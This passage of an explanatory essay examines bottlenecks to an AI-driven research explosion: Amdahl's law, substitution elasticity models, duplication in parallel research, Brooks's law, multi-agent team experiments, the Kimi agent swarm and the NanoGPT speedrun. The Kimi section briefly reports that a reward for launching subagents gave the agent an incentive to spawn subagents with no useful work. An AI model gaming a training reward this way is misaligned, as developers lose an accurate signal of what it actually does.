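- Research consists of different kinds of task, and progress requires all of them.
- AI speeds up only some of these tasks, and their share of the work stays the same.
- Each advance needs the tasks in the same proportions as before.
- Nobody speeds up the remaining tasks in another way, such as by hiring.

Few people would dispute that research needs several kinds of task, and in a software intelligence explosion the human workforce is fixed by definition. The other two premises are less secure. The share of work that AI can do is rising. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the proportions of tasks are fixed, a share of 26% limits the speedup to 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, while a share of 90% would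 allow a speedup of up to ten times. The reported share may overstate the gain, because the formula needs shares of the time research took before AI, and AI systems may do extra work that nobody would have done otherwise. Forecasting with Amdahl's law therefore also requires forecasting which tasks will stay human, and Chan and colleagues found no data on that.

The assumption of fixed proportions, under which extra work of one kind can never make up for a shortage of another, seems too strict for research. A laboratory with few people who are good at choosing experiments might run many mediocre experiments and have AI systems sort through the results.

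### How far one task can make up for another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a buyer who always chooses the cheapest combination that does the job shifts the ratio of the two inputs by about σ percent toward the one that became cheaper. When σ is zero, the ratio never changes.

Suppose a research program has two equally important tasks, choosing experiments and analyzing results, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. AI increases the amount of analysis without limit, while the amount of choosing stays the same. If σ is zero, the program produces no more research, because there are no additional experiments to analyze. If σ is 0.5, research output is the harmonic mean of the two amounts (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals), and it can at most double. If σ is 1, output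 is the geometric mean, so a hundredfold increase in analysis yields ten times as much research, and there is no upper limit. The scarce task limits output only when σ is below 1.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model of AI research on this idea. A laboratory has L human researchers, and its computing power runs AI systems that supply as much labor as X researchers. AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, weighted by the time they take people, and only people can do the rest. If the laboratory assigns people and computing power as well as possible, and AI labor is plentiful, its research output is

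R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks to nothing as AI labor grows. The second term then sets a ceiling on research:

ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

As σ goes to zero, the exponent goes to −1 and the ceiling becomes L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit. Researchers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − α) times as many people. If σ is above zero, the abundant output of the automated tasks also partly substitutes for the output of the others, which multiplies the ceiling by a further (1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1−σ)).

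If AI automates 90% of tasks, moving people to the remaining tasks raises the ceiling on output tenfold. Substitution between tasks raises it by another factor of 36.6 if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.61, the value Tadepalli used. The ceiling is then about 366 times what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, σ near 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
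|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 366 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

Getting close to the higher ceilings takes far more AI labor than human labor. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labor equal to 100 times the human workforce produces 68 times as much research, and 1,000 times the workforce produces about 207 times as much.

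These figures describe throughput. The model doesn't include the order of steps, so it can't be used to predict how soon a single project would finish. It also assumes that any researcher can move to any remaining task. If only three senior scientists can choose experiments and they already do nothing else, freeing a hundred programmers from coding doesn't let the laboratory choose experiments any faster. The tenfold gain from moving people then disappears, and if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the laboratory gains nothing.

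### Capability and efficiency

Most earlier models of a software intelligence explosion add up all research labor into a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can match one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that this would let enough first-year computer science students do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power does on those tasks, and he counts doing the same task better as efficiency.

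An explosion in his model requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labor becomes abundant, but the tasks that only humans can do still limit research output. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same AI labor over more tasks. Research output cannot exceed L + X, the sum of human and AI labor, so a company whose AI systems do the work of nine times its human staff can get at most ten times the research its staff would produce alone, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks.

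Both also have to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return: how many times efficiency, or the ceiling, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both returns are above one, each doubling of effort more than pays for the next, and progress accelerates. If either is below one, progress eventually slows. He estimates the returns from past growth rates:

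efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly AI systems come to need less computing power for the same performance, and found that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. He measured research effort by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07, barely above one.

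Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli assumed that AI takes over tasks from shortest to longest. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures imply that better software alone reduces the human-only share by about two-thirds a year. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

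Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both conditions held and an explosion followed. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning σ would remove only 2%.

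σ plays a small role, even though it greatly changes the ceilings in the table. Setting σ to zero and leaving the other main estimates alone lowers the capability return only to about 1.35, which is still above one. The ceiling is then exactly Amdahl's limit, which rises as the human-only share shrinks. Each doubling of research effort cuts that share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit by the same factor, while an explosion requires only that the limit double. On these numbers, even strictly fixed proportions would not prevent an explosion, provided AI kept taking over the remaining tasks at the same rate.

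The evidence for that rate is limited. Tadepalli estimated the effect of a longer time horizon from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can take months. When he included all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automated about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. With the 30% figure and fixed proportions, the capability return falls to about 0.5, and an explosion is impossible.

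A task's length is also an imperfect guide to whether AI will take it over. A person might spend five minutes deciding whether to approve a training run, and a company might keep leaving that decision to people long after AI can do a month of programming. If 5% of tasks stayed human permanently, the ceiling would stop rising at 20 times with fixed proportions, or at about 2,200 times with σ at 0.61. AI might also eventually do every task, which would remove this ceiling. Tadepalli's model doesn't cover that case or include the computing power that experiments need.

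In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported speedups among AI engineers suggest about 9% so far, though the figure has been rising. The paper also discusses how a shortage of human labor could weaken the loop if AI can help with only some parts of research. In a note on the paper, researchers at METR (2026) wrote that the evidence for any single bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

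### Better machines or more automated tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks whether research in general would gain more from AI that is much better at the tasks it already does or from AI that can do more of the tasks. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to maximize progress. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. His bottleneck parameter θ equals (σ − 1)/σ, and he mostly uses θ = −1, which is the same as σ = 0.5.

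About a third of research spending in the United States goes to things other than labor. If machines became infinitely productive at everything this third pays for, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. If AI could replace only half of that third, because laboratories still needed microscopes, buildings and electricity, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines did all the present machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones, progress would be four times faster. If they did 90% of the human tasks, it would be 225 times faster. To speed up progress tenfold, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, even if it is infinitely productive. If it takes over 60%, machines have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach the same speedup, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times.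 These are immediate gains, and they would shrink later if further discoveries became harder to make.

Benjamin Jones identifies Amdahl's law with θ = −1, because the law combines the speeds of a computer's parts as a harmonic mean. The comparison is misleading here, since θ applies to the amount of work done on each task, and the laboratory can move money toward the scarce tasks. Once it does, the limit at θ = −1 is the square of Amdahl's. His results are therefore much more favorable to AI than a direct application of Amdahl's law. With its fixed proportions, the law would give 1.5 times instead of 2.25 in the first example, and 15 times instead of 225 when AI takes over 90% of human tasks.

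History also suggests that the range of automated tasks matters more than how well machines do them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied the US economy using a similar model, in which they call the scarce tasks "weak links". They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. The figure is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated and when. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

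Jones and Tonetti also calculated that, with σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy. This assumes that the people who did this work don't move to other tasks. If they moved and were equally productive there, the formula for the research ceiling would give a gain of almost 80%.

In their simulations, automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines throughout the economy improve at the rate they have in private business as a whole, annual growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as quickly as in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. In the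 slower scenario, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are almost identical for 75 years, so an early acceleration would not show whether the last human tasks could be automated.

Some forecasts of explosive growth assume that this kind of bottleneck does not exist. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model with σ equal to 1, in which automating 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. The article acknowledges that bottlenecks are important, but finds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists' belief in weak links.

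### What is known about σ

According to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated σ for AI systems and human researchers working on different research tasks. He takes his value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of economic growth, and similar models use 0.5 or 0.67. These values are based on studies of how businesses substitute between capital and labor across the economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

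Jones and Tonetti chose a σ of 0.3, the average in a review of such studies. They argue that the true σ between tasks could be lower, because firms respond to expensive labor partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if σ is below 1, because an input's share of income then falls as it becomes more abundant.

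Benjamin Jones and a colleague studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical θ of about −1, or a σ of 0.5. But they compared teams made up of different people, so the result may not apply to people and machines. Jones also observes that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like the same rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even with σ at 1, if machines did a million times as much of a task with a 5% share of research, total output would only double.

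In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers and the computing power used for experiments. Their estimate depended heavily on how they measured that computing power.

Tadepalli allowed σ to vary from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated rises from 10 times to about 760,000 times. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling unless there is also reason to think that the proportions are nearly fixed.

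### Doing without the slow tasks

People who doubt that slow tasks will hold back AI research often argue that researchers would change how they do them. In the earlier example of a 100-day research project, experiments took 20 days and human review took 10, so extra AI copies could make the project at most 3.33 times faster. With almost unlimited analysis available, the researchers might choose their experiments better and need only half as many. AI systems might also check routine changes, reducing human review to three days. Together, these changes would cut the slow work to 13 days and raise the limit to 7.7 times.

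Some slow tasks may also be less necessary than their share of the time suggests. A team may run an extra experiment because its programmers will be busy for another week anyway, or have two people review a change because reviewing it is quick compared with writing it. If programming took almost no time, the team could decide that these steps were no longer worth the delay.

The reply is a good objection to fixed proportions, but a σ above zero already allows for this kind of substitution. That substitution accounts for the whole difference between a ceiling of 10 times and one of 366 times. Using a σ of 0.61 and then adding a bonus for better-chosen experiments counts the same gain twice.

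Substitution may also become harder as it goes on. Good analysis might replace half of a project's experiments fairly easily, but probably not the last one. If the 100-day project always needs at least five days of experiments and review, it can never run more than 20 times faster. The models assume that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. Studies of ordinary businesses can't test that assumption for a laboratory with a thousand times as much AI labor as human labor.

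AI can also create new human tasks. Benjamin Jones expects laboratories to add checks when a single mistake can ruin a project, and people may have to do some of this work. He also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers took over huge calculations but people still do much of the important work.

Better data from AI companies could settle part of this. Anthropic has sorted its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli notes that it has published only totals. The full list would help to estimate α, but not σ. Benjamin Jones suggests estimating σ through experiments that vary how much work goes into individual tasks and measure the effect on the whole project. For instance, a company could give some teams twice as much AI analysis and others twice as much human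 review, then compare their progress.

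## Duplication and coordination among many researchers

Even if AI could do every research task, a laboratory with twice as many researchers would probably not make progress twice as fast. Some of the new researchers would duplicate others' work, and everyone would spend more time exchanging findings. Some promising ideas would also depend on results that nobody had yet.

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. On average, 100 researchers try 63 different ideas and 200 researchers try 87, so doubling the workforce increases the number of ideas tried by only 37%. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would increase it by 90%, because they would rarely pick the same idea. If a manager assigned each researcher a different idea, the first 100 would never overlap, but the next 100 would have nothing to do until the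 results led to new ideas.

### A power law for research effort

Economists often summarize these losses in a single number. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that many models of AI research still use. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it is

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here, A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, E is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. The duplication parameter, λ (lambda), describes how progress responds when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, a value that some forecasters of AI takeoff use, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by about 1.6.

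| Parallel copies | Rate of progress, λ = 0.7 | Rate of progress, λ = 0.4 | Speedup of one job, 1% serial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 times | 2.5 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 25 times | 6.3 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 126 times | 16 times | 91 times |
| 1,000,000 | 15,800 times | 251 times | just under 100 times |

With λ at 0.7, Jones's power law gives a smaller gain than Amdahl's formula with a 1% serial fraction up to about 570 copies, and a larger one after that. Amdahl's speedup levels off at 100, while under the power law every tenfold increase in copies multiplies progress by about five. The power law describes throughput and Amdahl's formula describes how soon a particular job ends, so both could apply to the same laboratory.

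A small trial may not show whether speedup follows Amdahl's law or a power law. In an earlier example, ten agents finished a job five times faster than one, and the Karp–Flatt measure implied a maximum speedup of nine, however many agents were added. A power law with λ at 0.7 also gives a speedup of five for ten agents, but 126 for 1,000 agents.

The power law has no ceiling, but that is an assumption. In the example with 100 ideas, going from ten researchers to 100 increases the number of ideas tried as if λ were about 0.8. Going from 100 to 1,000 increases it as if λ were 0.2, and no team can try more than 100 ideas. A power law fitted to the smaller teams would badly overestimate how many ideas the larger ones try. Trammell argues that real research has a ceiling of this kind at any given time.

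### Estimates of λ

Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If technology keeps growing at a constant rate while research effort rises, E^λ must be growing exactly as fast as A^β, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Suppose the research workforce and the level of technology have both grown by 20% a year. That history would fit λ and β both being 1 or both being 0.4. But if the workforce suddenly became 1,000 times larger, progress would at first be 1,000 times faster if λ is 1, and about 16 times faster if λ is 0.4.

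Epoch AI estimated the ratio for several fields. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it helps. The estimate for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, based on the number of tests rather than the number of people as the measure of effort. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software, the middle estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate. For the US economy as a whole, the ratio was about 0.25 to 0.32.

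Tadepalli's efficiency return is a ratio of the same kind, and it has to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion to occur. But how much a laboratory would gain from a sudden increase in the number of copies depends on λ alone, so the ratio doesn't show it.

AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review of eight studies, found that countries with larger research efforts usually got more output per unit of input, while results for universities were mixed. These studies count papers, citations and patents. Paper counts can miss the duplication that λ is supposed to capture, because two teams that separately publish the same discovery produce two papers.

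Estimates based on human researchers may also be too low for AI in one respect. If a field hires its most able people first, average ability falls as the field grows, which makes extra researchers look less useful. This doesn't apply to copies of an AI system, which all have the same ability. Copies might duplicate each other's work more or less than people do, and we can't tell which from historical data on human research. The usual value of 0.7 is therefore a judgment, and the estimated output of a million copies depends heavily on which plausible value is used.

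### Brooks's law

Software managers struggled to coordinate large teams long before AI agents existed. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, explained in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* why adding people to a late project tends to make it later.

Adding people to a project can delay it, partly because they need training. Suppose five programmers have ten days of work left when five more join, and each newcomer needs six days of full-time teaching from one of the original five. No other work gets done in those six days. The ten programmers then need five more days, so the project finishes a day later than it would have without the newcomers. If teaching took four days, they would finish a day early.

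Researchers also have to communicate with each other. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for 1,000. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) notes that this is the number of possible conversations, not the number that take place. If 1,000 people are divided into 100 teams of ten and only the leaders talk to other teams, the number of pairs falls to 9,450. Information passing between teams then has to go through the leaders, who can become a bottleneck.

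Brooks also pointed out that some tasks can't be divided at all. He compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved.

Wu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among AI agents. They had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications, and found that tokens per agent were usually lowest with about eight agents. This is weak evidence for Brooks's law, because total token use kept rising with team size, and tokens per agent doesn't measure software quality or time taken. They then tried a more structured team with specialized roles and a coordinator, as Brooks had recommended for people. It produced software of competitive quality with a similar number of tokens, but took longer than other agent systems.

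### What copies avoid and what they add

AI copies avoid most of the time spent training newcomers. They share weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a new copy immediately has all the general skills of the others. A company can also give it another copy's notes or entire conversation, and the new copy can continue from that point. If the five newcomers in Brooks's example were AI copies, they would start work on the first day, and the project would finish in five days instead of ten if the remaining work could be divided.

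Once the copies start working on different tasks, they have to communicate, as human researchers do. Each message takes time and computing power to read. A copy that reads everything the others have written may have little capacity left for its own task.

Copies with the same weights are also more likely than people with different training and experience to overlook the same ideas and misinterpret experiments in the same way. This increases duplication and makes the copies less reliable reviewers of each other's work. A company can reduce the problem by giving copies different instructions or by mixing different models, but neither guarantees different ideas.

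### Teams with a fixed budget

Several experiments have compared teams of AI agents with single agents, and the results depend strongly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members worked independently, one with a coordinator, one whose members discussed the task, and one with both a coordinator and discussion. Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less computing power.

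| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis was easy to divide. One agent could study regulatory news while another read a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. But in the Minecraft tasks, each action changed what the agent could do next. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the ingredients and make the object in three turns. Teams split these steps among their members and spent much of their budget on messages.

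Across all six sets of tasks, teams did about as well on average as single agents, but they needed many more turns. A single agent took seven turns, while teams that discussed the task took 26, those with a coordinator took 28, and those that combined the two took 44. A formula fitted to these averages implies that doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one did best with fewer.

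Mixing models did not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models under a coordinator, the teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed the task scored two points higher.

The fixed budget makes this a useful test for a laboratory dividing a limited number of chips among its AI workers. But the budget was tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. In a team of four, each agent had about 1,200 tokens, or fewer than 1,000 words, for both thinking and communicating. The experiment also measured how often agents succeeded, not how soon they finished. A company that cared mainly about time could give each extra agent its own budget.

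### Critical steps in an agent swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 specifically to save time by working in parallel. A main agent divides the task and launches subagents, which report back when they finish. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, defines a measure of time based on the critical path:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (the main agent's steps + the steps of the longest-running subagent)

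A main agent might take one step to launch three parallel subagents, which take four, six and ten steps, and then one more step to combine their results. The system does 22 steps of work, but only 12 are critical because the two shorter branches run at the same time as the ten-step branch. Adding subagents speeds up the task only if it shortens the ten-step branch.

Moonshot AI trained the main agent under a limit on critical steps. The agent tended to fall back on doing everything alone, so the company added a reward for launching subagents. Because this gave the agent an incentive to launch subagents without giving them useful work, the company also rewarded completed subtasks. It phased out both rewards by the end of training. The agent's difficulty in learning to delegate suggests that some of the sequential work in current AI systems comes from a lack of skill at dividing tasks, not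 from the tasks themselves.

On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm needed at most a third of the time a single agent took to reach a given accuracy, and less than a quarter for the highest accuracy. The swarm also raised the model's score from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information. Both tests suit parallel work well because agents can look in different places at the same time.

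Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement gives a maximum of 100 subagents. For the later K2.6, the company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a maximum of 300 but still describes the swarm as 3 to 4.5 times faster. Tripling the limit therefore did not raise the reported speedup, but a serial fraction can't be calculated from these figures because they are only upper limits on swarm size.

Doing a lot of work in parallel is not necessarily useful. If ten subagents run the same ten-step search, they do 100 steps of work in the time of ten, but one of them would have found the same information. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a similar measure for research agents and warns that redundant subagents can inflate the speedup this way. Its measure also leaves out delays from communication and slow tools.

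### Coding teams and research swarms

Coding agents often work in parallel less than their designs allow. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs of each of three products on long coding tasks. The median overlap between subagents was 53% for Claude Code, 24% for OpenAI's Codex and 16% for Kimi Code. In about a quarter of the Codex runs, the system created subagents but never ran two at once. The large differences between products suggest that the amount of parallel work depends on how a system assigns tasks as well as on the tasks themselves.

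Parallel work isn't always why teams do better. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that could use up to 20 subagents. Each had to build a complete program and decide when the program was finished. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the program's pass rate on hidden tests by only one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

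Subagents helped more on hard tasks, apparently because they checked the original program more thoroughly. On a task to rebuild a database tool, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. When the researchers told the single agent to examine the original program's behavior first, it passed 75%. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added two percentage points.

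In longer runs of up to 20 hours of agent time, teams eventually overtook single agents at the same cost, unless the pieces of their code failed to work together. Part of their advantage came from starting subagents with an empty conversation, which stopped them from endlessly reworking the same code. Lyu and colleagues got a similar early benefit by restarting a single agent from time to time. One agent working in sequence can therefore get some of the gain that people attribute to parallel agents.

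Teams may gain more on tasks with many possible solutions. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had two hours to reduce the number of machine cycles a small program needed. A single agent got it down to 1,333 cycles for $39. One swarm reached 1,127 cycles for $60, but another, with less efficient software for running the agents, reached only 1,366 for $82. Whether a swarm beat the single agent therefore depended on that software.

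*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a similar search for materials models with unusual quantum properties. Swarms outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions and tools, partly because agents combined and extended each other's findings. On one model, the best score rose from 7.1 with five agents to 10.6 with 18, but only to 10.8 with 48. On another, the swarm of five did slightly better than the larger ones. With so few searches, luck may explain some of the differences, but sharing results seems to have helped more reliably than adding agents.

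### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Each record builds on the public code from earlier ones, so the contest provides an unusually detailed history of a research problem. METR counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, which together cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The average record reduced it by about 4%.

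METR estimated that people spent about 1,650 hours on these improvements, less than a year of full-time work for one person. If the improvements were independent, a large enough team could have found them all in the time the longest one took, perhaps 40 hours, which was the most that two leading contributors reported for any of six records. If each improvement depended on the one before, no team could have finished in less than the full 1,650 hours. The contest's parallelism, which is its work divided by its span, could therefore be anywhere from one to about 40. The records show the order in which people found the improvements, but not which ones depended on others.

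Many of the early improvements probably could have come at the same time. METR classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by the origin of their ideas. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. A large team could have tested many of the imported or adapted techniques at the start, but some were not yet available. Record 12, for example, gained 30% from a software tool that had only just come out.

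The search for a single improvement can also be highly parallel. Both contributors told METR that most of their time went to ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas in roughly three days, and the only idea that worked cut training time by 3.1%. Thirty agents with enough chips could have tried them all at once.

Other improvements depended on earlier ones. Record 60 made one part of the training calculation more efficient, which was useful only because the training method already included that calculation. One contributor found ideas by looking for oddities in the latest trained model, and those oddities reflected all the earlier changes. Improvements that teams find separately may also fail to add up, because two of them can remove the same inefficiency or need incompatible settings. To test this directly, researchers could give several teams the same early version of the code,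 merge their improvements and measure how much of the sum of their separate gains remained.

METR also found that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and this figure stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This suggests that progress did not get much harder over that range, so β was close to zero. The result can't be used to estimate λ, because METR added up everyone's hours without comparing periods with many people working to periods with few.

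METR's tests with AI agents give a reason to expect identical copies to duplicate much of each other's work. METR let six models try to improve on record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each run over five days. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, equivalent to one or two human records. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, but most were different combinations of the same few settings.

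METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model. Each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, as a person can pick only the apples within reach, so a second run mostly finds what the first one did. If so, λ for identical agents would fall toward zero once they had found most of the improvements they could. A more capable model could find others, and both companies have released stronger models since.

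The agents did benefit from running their experiments in parallel. In earlier runs, METR had given each agent one machine with eight chips. With four such machines, the agents spent less time waiting for results and used up their token budgets about twice as fast.

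## Experiments and training runs that take a fixed time

In the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent can test an idea in a few minutes. Large experiments and training runs at a leading AI company take far longer. The company may have too few chips for them, or their steps may have to happen one after another.

### Why training happens in sequence

During training, a language model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and the computer calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the errors. The computer uses the result, called the gradient, to adjust all the weights slightly, then repeats the process with new text. Each gradient depends on the weights from the previous update, so the updates have to happen one after another.

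The calculations within each update must also happen in sequence, because each layer of a model works on the output of the one before. The calculation goes forward through all the layers to make the predictions, then backward through them to find the gradient. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyzes a simplified model in which every layer needs two large multiplications in each direction. With 100 layers, each update therefore needs 400 multiplications in a row, even if many chips share each multiplication or work on different passages.

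### Critical batch size

The batch size is the amount of data the model processes before each update. With a small batch, the gradient is mostly noise, because a few passages are a poor sample of all text. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so each update can achieve more and the run needs fewer of them. Eventually the gradient is so accurate that more data hardly changes it. The batch size at which this starts is called the critical batch size.

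McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple relationship between the number of updates and the amount of data needed to reach a given level of performance. If B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size, their equations give

updates = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Here, S_min is the fewest updates that could work, however large the batches, and E_min is the least data that could work, however small the batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min/S_min. At that size, the run takes twice the minimum updates and twice the minimum data.

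Suppose S_min is 100,000 updates and the critical batch size is 4 million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 500 billion |
| 4 million | 200,000 | 800 billion |
| 16 million | 125,000 | 2 trillion |
| 64 million | 106,250 | 6.8 trillion |

If the company adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each update takes about the same time. Raising the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens then shortens the run by 60% and uses 60% more data. Raising it from 16 million to 64 million shortens the run by only 15% and uses 3.4 times as much data.

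The first equation has the same form as Amdahl's law. The minimum number of updates acts as the serial part, and the rest shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of chips. If one group of chips handles batches of 1 million tokens, the serial fraction is 100,000/500,000, or 20%, so adding more groups can't make the run more than five times faster.

The critical batch size varies greatly between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found useful batches of tens of thousands of examples for image recognition and millions for learning to play the video game Dota 2. The critical size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it by copying a partly trained language model, continuing each copy with a different batch size, and finding the largest batch that did no worse than the smaller ones. The critical size was close to zero at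 the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling the size twice, they trained a model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates.

Longer runs can use larger batches, but not in proportion. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size rises with the scale of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses its results in the form

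critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

With ten times as much data, the critical batch size is about three times larger, so training still takes about 3.4 times as many updates. A bigger training run therefore has a longer critical path, as the larger Sandia simulations did.

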